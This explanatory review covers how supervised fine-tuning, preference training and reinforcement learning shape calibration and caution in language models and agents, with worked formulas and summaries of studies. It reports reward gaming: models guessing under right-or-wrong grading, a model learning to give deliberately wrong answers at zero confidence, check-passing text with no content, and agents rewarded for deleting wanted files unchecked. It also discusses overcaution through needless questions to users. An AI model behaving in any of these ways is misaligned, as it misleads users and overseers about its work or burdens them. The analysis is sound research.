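# How post-training affects calibration and caution in language model agents

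## Calibration, caution and the steps of post-training

Pretraining teaches a large language model to predict text by fitting it to a very large collection of documents. The resulting pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, which is all the training after that, turns it into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that works through tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a command line. Post-training aims mostly to improve skill, but it can also change the model's calibration (the match between its confidence and how often it is right) and its caution (its tendency to check, ask or stop before a risky action).

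Suppose a user asks an agent to clear the junk out of a Downloads folder. Most of the files are easy to judge, such as installers for programs already on the machine, but one is a spreadsheet called budget_old_FINAL. The name suggests a superseded draft, yet someone edited the file last week. The agent's confidence is its estimate of how likely the file is to be junk. Its estimates are well calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the files it rates as 90% likely to be junk really are junk. Its caution shows in what it then does with the spreadsheet, which could be to delete it, move it to a folder for review, ask the user, or leave it alone and mention it at the end. The model may not fully control that choice, because the harness (the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and permissions) may block every deletion until the user approves it.

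### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are right. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, its accuracy is 60%, which is 30 percentage points below its confidence, so it is overconfident.

Real confidence values vary from answer to answer, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, measure the gap in each bin and take the average, weighted by the size of the bin. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, give the formula as:

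ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. The ten answers above all sit in one bin, so their ECE is 0.30. A lower ECE is better, and zero is a perfect score.

An ECE of zero also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence scores are useful. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that a constant forecast is perfectly calibrated if it equals the average success rate. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to double-check. Yaldiz and colleagues even treat a model as uncalibrated for practical purposes when its scores cluster in a narrow range. The ECE also depends on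 how the researcher chooses the bins, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice alone can change which method scores best.

For these reasons most careful studies report at least one other number. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It needs no bins, and lower is better. The AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

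AUROC = Pr(cᵢ > cⱼ given yᵢ = 1 and yⱼ = 0)

In words, it is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Four imaginary models, each right on six answers out of ten, show how far the measures can come apart (the ECE here uses ten bins of equal width):

| Confidence the model gives | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
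| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on all ten answers | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 99% on the six right answers, 95% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The Brier score distinguishes the constant 60% forecaster from the model that sorts its answers into likely and unlikely, although both have an ECE of zero. Lin and colleagues describe the score as a reliability term, which is zero under perfect calibration, minus a resolution term, which rewards separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. That last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all four models. Overconfidence adds 0.09 for the model that always reports 90%, and resolution subtracts 0.04 for the one that uses both 80% and 40%. The last row shows that a perfect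 AUROC doesn't guarantee calibration, since the model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one but still gives four wrong answers 95% confidence.

Agents' tasks have many steps, and an agent can be well calibrated on each step without being well calibrated on the whole task. Lin and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-step task that succeeds only if both steps do, where a single coin flip decides both outcomes. If heads makes both steps succeed and tails makes both fail, 50% confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two figures gives 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead heads makes only the first step succeed and tails only the second, each step still succeeds half the time and the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds. Steps in real agent work also depend on one another, since each builds on the output of earlier ones. Good calibration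 on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent is well calibrated about whether it has finished a job properly.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Token-probability confidence, one of three main ways researchers measure a model's confidence, is the probability the model assigns to its answer as it produces it. When the answer is a single token (a word or a piece of one), such as "yes", Yaldiz and colleagues use the probability of that token given everything before it. For longer answers, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the mean probability of the answer's tokens.

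Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports when asked. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) requests a whole number from 0 to 100, and defines 0 as almost no chance of being correct and 100 as total certainty. Hedges such as "probably" also express confidence, but less precisely.

The remaining method is to measure agreement between repeated samples. The researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts how often it gives the same answer. If seven runs out of ten classify the spreadsheet as junk, the confidence is 70%. This works without access to the model's probabilities, but it requires a rule for when two answers count as the same. Such a rule is harder to write for actions than for sentences, because actions have to be compared by their consequences.

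Some of these figures measure confidence better than others. Across the 30 experimental settings in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), agreement between samples had roughly twice the resolution of stated confidence and the best Brier score, but took about ten times as much computation. Stated confidence changed with the format of the question. Earlier studies disagree on whether stated or token-probability confidence is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can change with the measurement method, even when the answers are identical.

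Training can also change one measure of confidence and leave the others roughly the same. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares a model's output probabilities at every position in the reply before and after training to improve its stated confidence. Almost all the change was in the digit that gives the confidence, while the reasoning before it stayed largely the same. So a finding that some step of post-training "damages calibration" is incomplete unless the kind of confidence is specified, and studies that seem to contradict each other sometimes measured different things.

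### What counts as caution

Caution is easiest to define by an agent's observable behavior, which requires no assumptions about what happens inside the model. A cautious agent abstains when it has no good answer, asks for clarification when the request is unclear, confirms before taking an irreversible step, stops when the work leads outside the task, and reports what it left undone.

The source of the uncertainty determines which of these acts is right. Lin and colleagues separate ambiguity in the request, which calls for a question to the user, from missing knowledge, which calls for looking something up or handing over the task. The spreadsheet case involves both. The agent could open the file to check whether a newer version contains the same figures, but it would have to ask whether the user likes to keep old drafts. A single confidence score combines both kinds of uncertainty, so it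 doesn't indicate which remedy fits.

Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by hesitating needlessly. If an agent asks permission for each of 200 files, it returns the work to the user, who soon starts clicking "approve" without reading the requests. A test that counts only harmful actions would give a perfect score to an agent that does nothing, so a fair test of caution also needs tasks where the agent should simply proceed.

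There is some evidence of a link between calibration and caution. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes tests of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, on multiple-choice questions with the option to abstain. Two measures of confidence accounted for the model's abstentions. Once the researchers had controlled for them, whether the answer was correct barely helped predict abstention (an AUROC of 0.51). In that setting, at least, confidence influences whether the model abstains.

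Whether an agent should delete the spreadsheet depends on the stakes as well as its confidence. Let p be the probability that the spreadsheet is junk, b the benefit of removing a junk file, and c the harm of deleting a file that the user wanted. Deleting is worthwhile on average only if p × b exceeds (1 − p) × c, which means that p must be above c / (b + c). If losing the budget is fifty times as bad as leaving a junk file in place, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%. An agent that deletes the file at 90% confidence has therefore acted rashly, even if it is perfectly calibrated. If deleted files go to a recycle bin, c may drop to twice b and the threshold to 67%, which makes the same deletion reasonable. Lin and colleagues likewise use recoverability to distinguish two situations with equal risk of failure. Nobody writes b and c into a language model, so whatever trade-off its behaviour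 reflects comes from its training and instructions. Either can produce a bad trade-off even when the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

The agent also needs permission to act, however confident it is. If it finds a backup in another folder and is justifiably 99.9% sure that the backup is obsolete, deleting it is still out of scope, because the user asked about Downloads. An agent that takes "tidy up" to cover the whole disk will make this mistake even if its estimates are accurate.

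### The steps of post-training

Developers usually build an assistant in several steps, each with its own data and measure of success. Commercial developers publish few details, so the clearest description comes from an open recipe, one whose data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) are public. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes such a recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, which starts from the pretrained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

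Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It trains the model on prompts with example answers, raising the probability of each answer by minimising −log p(answer | prompt), in the notation of Yaldiz and colleagues. This teaches the model to respond as an assistant and begins to teach it the skills its developers want. Tülu 3 used 939,344 prompts, with answers from people or from strong models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 12% of the prompts concern safety and "non-compliance", which includes requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer or are beyond what the model can support, so SFT already includes some training in holding back. Lambert and colleagues also found it useful to add contrastive prompts, which kept the model from refusing safe requests.

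Preference training works on comparisons. Each item is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model to score the better answer higher, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Tülu 3 uses, skips the reward model and maximises this quantity over the pairs:

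log σ( β log [π(better) / π₀(better)] − β log [π(worse) / π₀(worse)] )

Here π is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this step began, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the old one. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Tülu 3 uses a variant that divides each logarithm by the length of the answer, to counter a bias towards long replies. The step is meant to improve overall quality as a judge sees it, including qualities that no program can check.

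For each prompt, Lambert and colleagues collected four answers from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred answer in the pair. The honesty scale addresses calibration directly. A confident and entirely wrong answer gets 1, "I don't know" gets 3, a correct but unsure answer gets 4, and a correct and confident answer gets 5. An answer without any hedge counts as confident. Tülu 3's training therefore explicitly rewards matching confidence to correctness, but the honesty rating is a quarter of the average and depends on GPT-4o's own judgment of what is correct.

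Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with an automatic check, with the aim of improving skills where success is easy to verify. The model attempts a problem, a program compares the result with a known answer or a rule, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Tülu 3 used 29,946 prompts: 7,473 grade-school maths problems, 7,500 harder ones, and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a required number of paragraphs. A correct attempt scored 10 points and any other attempt 0, so "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer. Training also penalised the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. When that penalty was set low, some runs produced text that passed the check but had no meaningful content. The benchmarks that guided development covered knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding, instruction-following, chat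 and safety, but none measured calibration.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same institute then applied the recipe to its own pretrained models. This matters for research because OLMo 2 is open from its pretraining data onwards, while Tülu 3 starts from another company's model. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

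| Step | Tülu 3 | OLMo 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B, 405B) | OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B, 32B) |
| SFT | 939,344 prompts | 939,104 prompts (7B, 13B); 866,138 (1B, 32B) |
| Preference training (DPO) | 271,409 pairs (8B); 334,302 (70B) | about 366,700 prompts (7B); 377,700 (13B) |
| RLVR | Maths and checkable instructions, one mixed set | Same kinds of prompt; two extra maths rounds for 13B |

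Stages with the same name differed somewhat between OLMo 2 sizes, which affects any comparison of the RLVR stage across them. After the first round of RLVR, the 13B model did worse at maths than an earlier development version, so Walsh and colleagues ran another round on the grade-school problems and then one on the harder set. They trained the 7B and 13B models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which relies on a learned estimate of how well an attempt is likely to score. For the 1B and 32B models they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at one problem and compares each with the group's average. They also removed material that mentioned a date cutoff from the SFT data for the 1B and 32B models, because they had linked it to invented cutoff dates and to replies that open with a disclaimer about being an AI.

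The order of the steps also varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints of Apertus 1.5, another open model, which went through reinforcement learning before DPO and then a final alignment stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of the successor to OLMo 2. One reasons at length before it answers, one replies directly, and one was trained with reinforcement learning straight from the pretrained model, without SFT. The model released with *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) also has public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

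Training for agents uses the same methods on different material. In SFT, the examples are records of tool use, in which the model issues a command, receives the result and continues from there. In reinforcement learning, each attempt is a whole task, often with a reward only at the end, for instance when a test suite passes. The purpose is to get long jobs done. Whether the reward also encourages caution depends on what the check covers. For the Downloads folder, a script might check only that every PDF has reached the right subfolder. The model would then receive the same reward even if it deleted the budget spreadsheet.

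Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 do not target tool use, so their checkpoints are more informative about confidence in answers than about caution in taking actions. Olmo 3 adds SFT data made specifically for function calling, the format in which a model invokes a tool. DR Tulu, a model for long research tasks on the web, is closer to a published agent recipe. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), its developers released the weights, training data, code and search infrastructure. However, it starts from an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the finished weights but the pretraining data and recipe are not fully public.

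## Theory: what each training objective rewards

A small example shows what each step of post-training should do to confidence. Suppose that for one type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and nothing in the wording distinguishes the two cases. Let a be the probability that the model answers A, which is also its token-probability confidence in A. Because A is right 60% of the time regardless of a, the model is calibrated only at a = 0.6.

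### Supervised fine-tuning matches frequencies

SFT minimises −log p(answer | prompt) over its examples. If every example gives the right answer, 60% of them show A, and the average loss (with natural logarithms, as throughout) is:

L(a) = −0.6 log a − 0.4 log(1 − a)

The slope of this curve, −0.6/a + 0.4/(1 − a), is zero at a = 0.6, where the loss is at its minimum of 0.67, so the optimum is calibrated. The loss climbs to 0.98 at a = 0.9 and 1.85 at a = 0.99, because the examples that show B add much more loss as their probability approaches zero. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives the general result that minimising this loss, which statisticians call maximum likelihood, also minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

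A calibrated model can still be wrong often. If it assigns 60% probability to one answer and 40% to another, and samples its answer from those probabilities, it is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Always choosing the more probable answer raises accuracy to 60% without changing the probabilities.

Pretraining minimises the same loss, and a calibrated pretrained model must make some errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong. A model that said "I don't know" instead would no longer match the frequencies of its training text, so losing some of this kind of calibration may be an improvement.

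### Reward maximisation sharpens

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, reinforcement learning maximises the average score. When answer A is right 60% of the time and B is right the other 40%, a model that picks A with probability a has an expected reward of 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a, which is highest at a = 1. Moving from picking A 60% of the time to picking it every time raises the expected reward from 0.52 to 0.60. It also raises the model's confidence in A to 100%, although A is still wrong 40% of the time. The reward does not discourage this overconfidence, because a wrong answer scores 0 whether the model's confidence was 51% or 99%.

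*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that it would happen even with a perfect reward function. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, the optimum can spread its probability over all of them. Under a right-or-wrong reward, every mixture of correct responses earns the same, so *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) overstates the result when it claims that any optimum puts all its probability on a single correct response. Concentrating on correct responses does no harm on a question the model can work out, since the model ends up both sure and right. The harm occurs on questions like the 60/40 type, and on new questions that resemble ones the model has learnt to answer with near-certainty.

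Developers can restrain this drift with a penalty like Tülu 3's, so that training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. Setting the derivative for each answer y to zero yields

r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

where r is the reward, π₀ and π are the probabilities before and after training, and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranged, this becomes:

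π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the starting model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, and β is 0.1. The average rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so A gets a weight of 0.6 × e⁶ ≈ 242 and B gets 0.4 × e⁴ ≈ 22. A's new probability is therefore about 92%.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. In the example, though, the prior already reflects how often each answer is right, so the update counts the same evidence twice. Tuning β doesn't solve the problem, because different question types need different values. From a 50/50 start, a β of about 0.49 gives a 60/40 split, but matching a 90/10 split requires about 0.36. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise identifies the expected-reward objective itself as the source of the pressure to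 collapse, which the penalty only opposes.

According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula covers both RLHF and RLVR, which differ only in where the reward comes from. Sharpening therefore applies to anything the reward favours, including style. If a reward model scores a confident phrasing 0.1 higher than a hedged phrasing of the same answer, the odds of the confident phrasing over the hedged one rise by a factor of e (about 2.7) at β = 0.1, whether or not the answer is right.

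A similar argument applies to DPO. Suppose the judge always prefers the correct answer, so A wins 60% of the pairs for this question type. Let Δ be the change in A's log-odds, log[a/(1 − a)], since the start of training. In the DPO loss, σ(βΔ) is the predicted chance that A wins a pair. Maximum likelihood fits that prediction to the data, so σ(βΔ) = 0.6 and Δ = log(1.5)/β. At β = 0.1, the odds of A grow about 58-fold, and a model that started at 60/40 ends at 99% A. The prediction of the judge's preference is calibrated, but the model's probability of answering A is not. As Xie and colleagues note, the loss depends only on the change relative to the starting model, not on the absolute probability of an answer. If A won every pair, the loss would keep falling as Δ grew, with no finite optimum.

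The table gives the probability of A at the optimum for a model that starts at 60/40.

| β | Expected reward with KL penalty | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 99% | above 99.9% |

In the middle column, only the ratio of reward to β matters, so Tülu 3's 10 points for a correct answer would have the same effect at β = 1 as 1 point at β = 0.1.

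### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

So far we have assumed that the model always answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that abstaining never improves the expected score under right-or-wrong grading. A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Even guessing someone's birthday at random scores 1/365 on average. The proof requires only that some answer has a chance of being correct.

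The KL formula shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a starting model abstains on four in five questions where its best guess has a 30% chance of being correct. At β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of guessing by e³ ≈ 20, so the model then abstains on only about one in six of these questions.

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed in 2025 used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They contribute indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and models. In RLVR, by contrast, the right-or-wrong grade is itself the training signal.

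The remedy is to charge for errors. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). An answer with chance p of being right then earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if p is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 (the 2025 preprint gives 2 by mistake), so answering A when p is 60% scores −0.6 on average, and the model should abstain. The rule for deleting the budget spreadsheet has the same form. If the benefit b is 1 and the harm c is t/(1 − t), its threshold of c/(b + c) equals t.

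Tülu 3's honesty scale also contains a threshold of this kind. A confident answer scores 5 if right and 1 if wrong, so its expected score is 1 + 4p, where p is the probability that it is right. "I don't know" scores 3, so on this scale alone, a confident answer has the higher expected score only when p is above 50%.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, because the right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use. For example, inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for a lift. Their 2026 paper tests this proposal on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average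 scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

The same experiment shows how looking only at accuracy can lead developers to reject a useful fix. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 without a stated rubric, but raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55 with a stated penalty of 1.

### Rewarding honest confidence

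A penalty for errors teaches the model when to answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and subtract a Brier term from the reward:

reward = y − (q − y)²

With y equal to 1 or 0 as before, and p the chance of being right, the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, the term (q − p)² penalises misreported confidence and is zero only when q = p. The other term, p², grows with accuracy, so the model should still choose A. With honest confidence, the expected reward is 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B. If the model chooses A but claims 100% confidence, its expected reward falls to 0.20. It therefore maximises its reward by answering A every time and saying that it is 60% sure.

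Without the point for correctness, an honest model's expected reward would be −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero whether the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence would then be an optimal strategy.

The choice of scoring rule matters as well. A logarithmic term, y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q), also makes q = p the best report for any given answer. The total for an honest report becomes:

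p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

At p = 0.3, this expected reward is 0.30 − 0.36 − 0.25 = −0.31. The model does better by deliberately giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence, which earns 0. The same is true whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, which includes A in the running example. Damani and colleagues attribute the difference between the Brier and logarithmic rewards to the size of the penalties. At confidence p, the Brier penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by 1 − 2p, which is never more than the one point awarded for correctness. With the logarithmic penalty, the gap is log[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches zero.

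A model trained with the logarithmic term on a toy prediction task designed to keep it uncertain learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Training on HotpotQA, a set of questions with supporting passages, did not produce this behavior. The bad incentive exists in both cases, but whether a model learns to exploit it seems to depend on the data and the model.

The Brier reward does not train a model to abstain. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct, given with 30% confidence, earns 0.09 on average, which is more than the zero reward for abstaining. The model learns to report its confidence in each guess, and the user or the harness has to decide which guesses are reliable enough to act on.

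Ma and colleagues derive a conflict between accuracy and calibration for an overconfident model whose more confident responses are more often right. Making correct responses more likely also raises the model's average confidence, whereas better calibration requires lowering it. This result is compatible with that of Damani and colleagues, who describe the best possible end point of training rather than the direction of a single step. Ma and colleagues also treat accuracy as fixed when they calculate how confidence should change. But accuracy rises in the same step, and by at least as much as average confidence if the confidence attached to each response stays the same. The conflict is a good reason to train answers and confidence on separate signals, as Ma and colleagues do, but it doesn't prove that training for accuracy must widen the gap between confidence and accuracy.

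### From answers to actions

For agents, the equivalent of right-or-wrong grading is checking whether the task is complete. Kalai and colleagues observe that binary grading gives no credit for requesting clarification, and they list the software repair benchmark SWE-bench as pass-or-fail, since a patch succeeds if it passes the unit tests. This grading rewards guessing in agents too. If an agent isn't sure what the user meant but has a 30% chance of finishing the job anyway, continuing scores 0.3 on average, while stopping or asking a question that nobody answers scores 0.

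As in the Downloads example, side effects that the check doesn't measure don't lower the reward. Suppose the agent can either open each doubtful file before deleting it or go by the name alone. If both methods pass the check equally often, the KL formula leaves their relative frequency unchanged, so training makes the agent neither more nor less careful. But care usually takes time. Say the careful method finishes within the step limit in 85% of attempts and the careless one in 90%. A model that starts out careful 80% of the time will be careful about 71% of the time after training at β = 0.1, and never if there is no KL penalty. Neither result depends on how many wanted files the agent deletes. This prediction considers only the scoring rule, and a real agent may also carry over habits of caution from other training.

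Completion-only rewards can favour asking questions if someone replies. If the training environment includes a simulated user, a question that raises the chance of success from 30% to 95% raises the expected reward by 0.65. But this also encourages the agent to ask too much, because even a question that raises the chance by a tenth of a percentage point increases the expected reward, which doesn't account for the user's time. To make the right amount of caution optimal, a reward has to penalise both interruptions and harm. Subtracting c from the reward for each wanted file the agent deletes would restore the threshold of c/(b + c), but only for harms that the developer thought to check for.

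### Where trained models can depart from the theory

A model's token probabilities can become sharper without its stated confidence becoming less well calibrated. The model states its confidence in a separate piece of text, which a reward for correctness alone does not score. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that the stated confidence of models trained with RLHF was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

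Token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before it answers. Suppose its reasoning leads to A in 60% of attempts and to B in the rest. The reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes it, so the answer token may get nearly 100% probability either way. Confidence measured by agreement between samples would be a calibrated 60%, while confidence measured by token probability would be severely overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues diagnose a similar problem in Qwen3 models, where the answer token mostly extracts a decision already present in the reasoning. They sampled 64 outputs per question from the starting model and concluded that it offered no calibrated paths for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

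SFT calibrates a model only to the distribution of the training examples. If the person or model writing the examples has the same uncertainty and always gives the likelier answer, A appears in every example. The maximum-likelihood optimum is then 100% A, the same as under pure reward maximisation. Repeated passes over a small dataset can have a similar effect, because the model may memorise individual questions, each with a single answer, and lose the 60/40 pattern across them.

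Finite training also rarely reaches the optimum. In the running example, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of A is 0.2 × a(1 − a). It falls from 0.048 at a = 0.6 to 0.002 at a = 0.99, so sharpening slows well before it is complete. Many researchers, including Yaldiz and colleagues and Damani and colleagues, now leave out the KL penalty. The formal optimum is then full collapse, and how close a model gets to it depends partly on how long it trains. In one GRPO run by Ma and colleagues, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

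Overconfidence is also slow to correct because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. It also proves that the gradient towards a rarely used confidence value is correspondingly small. If the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, the reward with the Brier term averages −0.27 for claiming 90% confidence and 0.09 for honestly stating 30%. But if the model states 30% only once in a thousand responses, a group of 32 attempts has about a 3% chance of including it, so most updates never compare the two. Training may instead shift the model between a few high values until its average confidence is about right, which lowers the ECE without making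 stated confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

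## Controlled experiments: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning compared

The theory predicts that SFT on correct answers calibrates a model's token probabilities, and that rewarding correct answers pushes those probabilities towards 0 or 1. The most direct test is to train copies of one starting model in different ways and compare them. Two teams at Amazon did this in 2026, and both concluded that SFT makes models calibrated and that reinforcement learning makes them overconfident. Their results support the first claim better than the second.

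### Reinforcement learning left confidence where it was

Yaldiz and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on two tasks, with 500 examples of each. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and OpenAI Moderation has prompts to classify as safe or unsafe. The researchers also tested the models on related datasets not used in training, OpenBookQA for the first task and XSTest for the second. The SFT target was only the correct option or label. RLVR used GRPO, with one point for a correct answer, none for a wrong one and no KL penalty. Confidence is the probability of the answer token. The table gives accuracy and ECE for the smallest model.

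| Test set | Starting model | After SFT | After RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.5%, 0.299 | 68.6%, 0.074 | 73.7%, 0.244 |
| OpenBookQA (not in training) | 78.8%, 0.190 | 79.2%, 0.046 | 86.2%, 0.115 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 82.2%, 0.162 | 83.7%, 0.035 | 87.8%, 0.122 |
| XSTest (not in training) | 74.9%, 0.230 | 76.0%, 0.119 | 79.8%, 0.202 |

The larger models follow the same pattern. SFT had a lower ECE than RLVR in all twelve combinations of model and test set, while RLVR was more accurate in eleven. But RLVR still had a lower ECE than the starting model in all twelve.

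When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy and ECE gives the average confidence. For the 1.7B model on CommonsenseQA, that is about 97% before training, 98% after RLVR and 76% after SFT. RLVR barely changed confidence, and the ECE fell because accuracy rose. Yaldiz and colleagues give the same explanation when they discuss the results, although their abstract says that RLVR "produces extremely overconfident models".

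The comparison also confounds training method with reasoning, because the SFT models answered immediately while the RLVR models reasoned first. The study had no RLVR model that answered directly and no SFT model that had learned to reason, so the difference in ECE could come from the reasoning as much as from the training objective. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on the test set, which probably makes both methods look slightly better than they are.

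### The answer token copies the reasoning

Yaldiz and colleagues' own diagnosis makes this confound look important. They sampled 64 outputs per question from the starting models, and in 95% to nearly 100% of these outputs, the model gave the answer token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. They then replaced the model's reasoning for each question with reasoning from a different question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases and still gave it a probability close to 1.

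The swap supports the view that the answer token mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning. The model may still have usable information about its own uncertainty, which agreement between samples could reveal, but the study did not measure that agreement. A few less confident samples would not have solved the problem, because a reward for correctness does not favour them.

Their repair gives the answer token its own training signal. GRPO trains the reasoning as before. If the answer is right, an additional loss pulls its token towards 100%, and if the answer is wrong, the loss pulls the token towards an even split between the K options. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best response to that mixture is a confidence of:

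p + (1 − p)/K

This is close to p when there are many options, but with two options and 88% accuracy it still overstates confidence by six percentage points. In practice, the repair cut the 1.7B model's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.244 to 0.160 with no loss of accuracy. On OpenBookQA, the 4B and 8B models ended up better calibrated than they were after SFT.

A correction applied after training can work as well as the repair. Isotonic regression uses held-out examples to fit a rising curve from the model's confidence to its observed accuracy. On OpenAI Moderation, it reduced the ECE of the ordinary 1.7B RLVR model from 0.122 to 0.048, while the repair on its own reached 0.087. It transferred less well to XSTest, where the ECE fell from 0.202 to 0.128. A developer who has labelled examples from the intended use can remove much of the overconfidence without retraining the model, but the correction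 is less reliable on new kinds of input.

### The same data with three objectives

Xie and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison. They gave copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct 1,600 steps of SFT, GRPO or DPO on the same data from seven tasks. In four tasks the model picks a label, and its confidence is the probability of that label relative to the other permitted labels. In the other three (grade-school maths, and trivia with and without supporting documents) it writes an answer and then gets the question "Is this answer correct?" Its confidence is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The averages over the seven tasks were:

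| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
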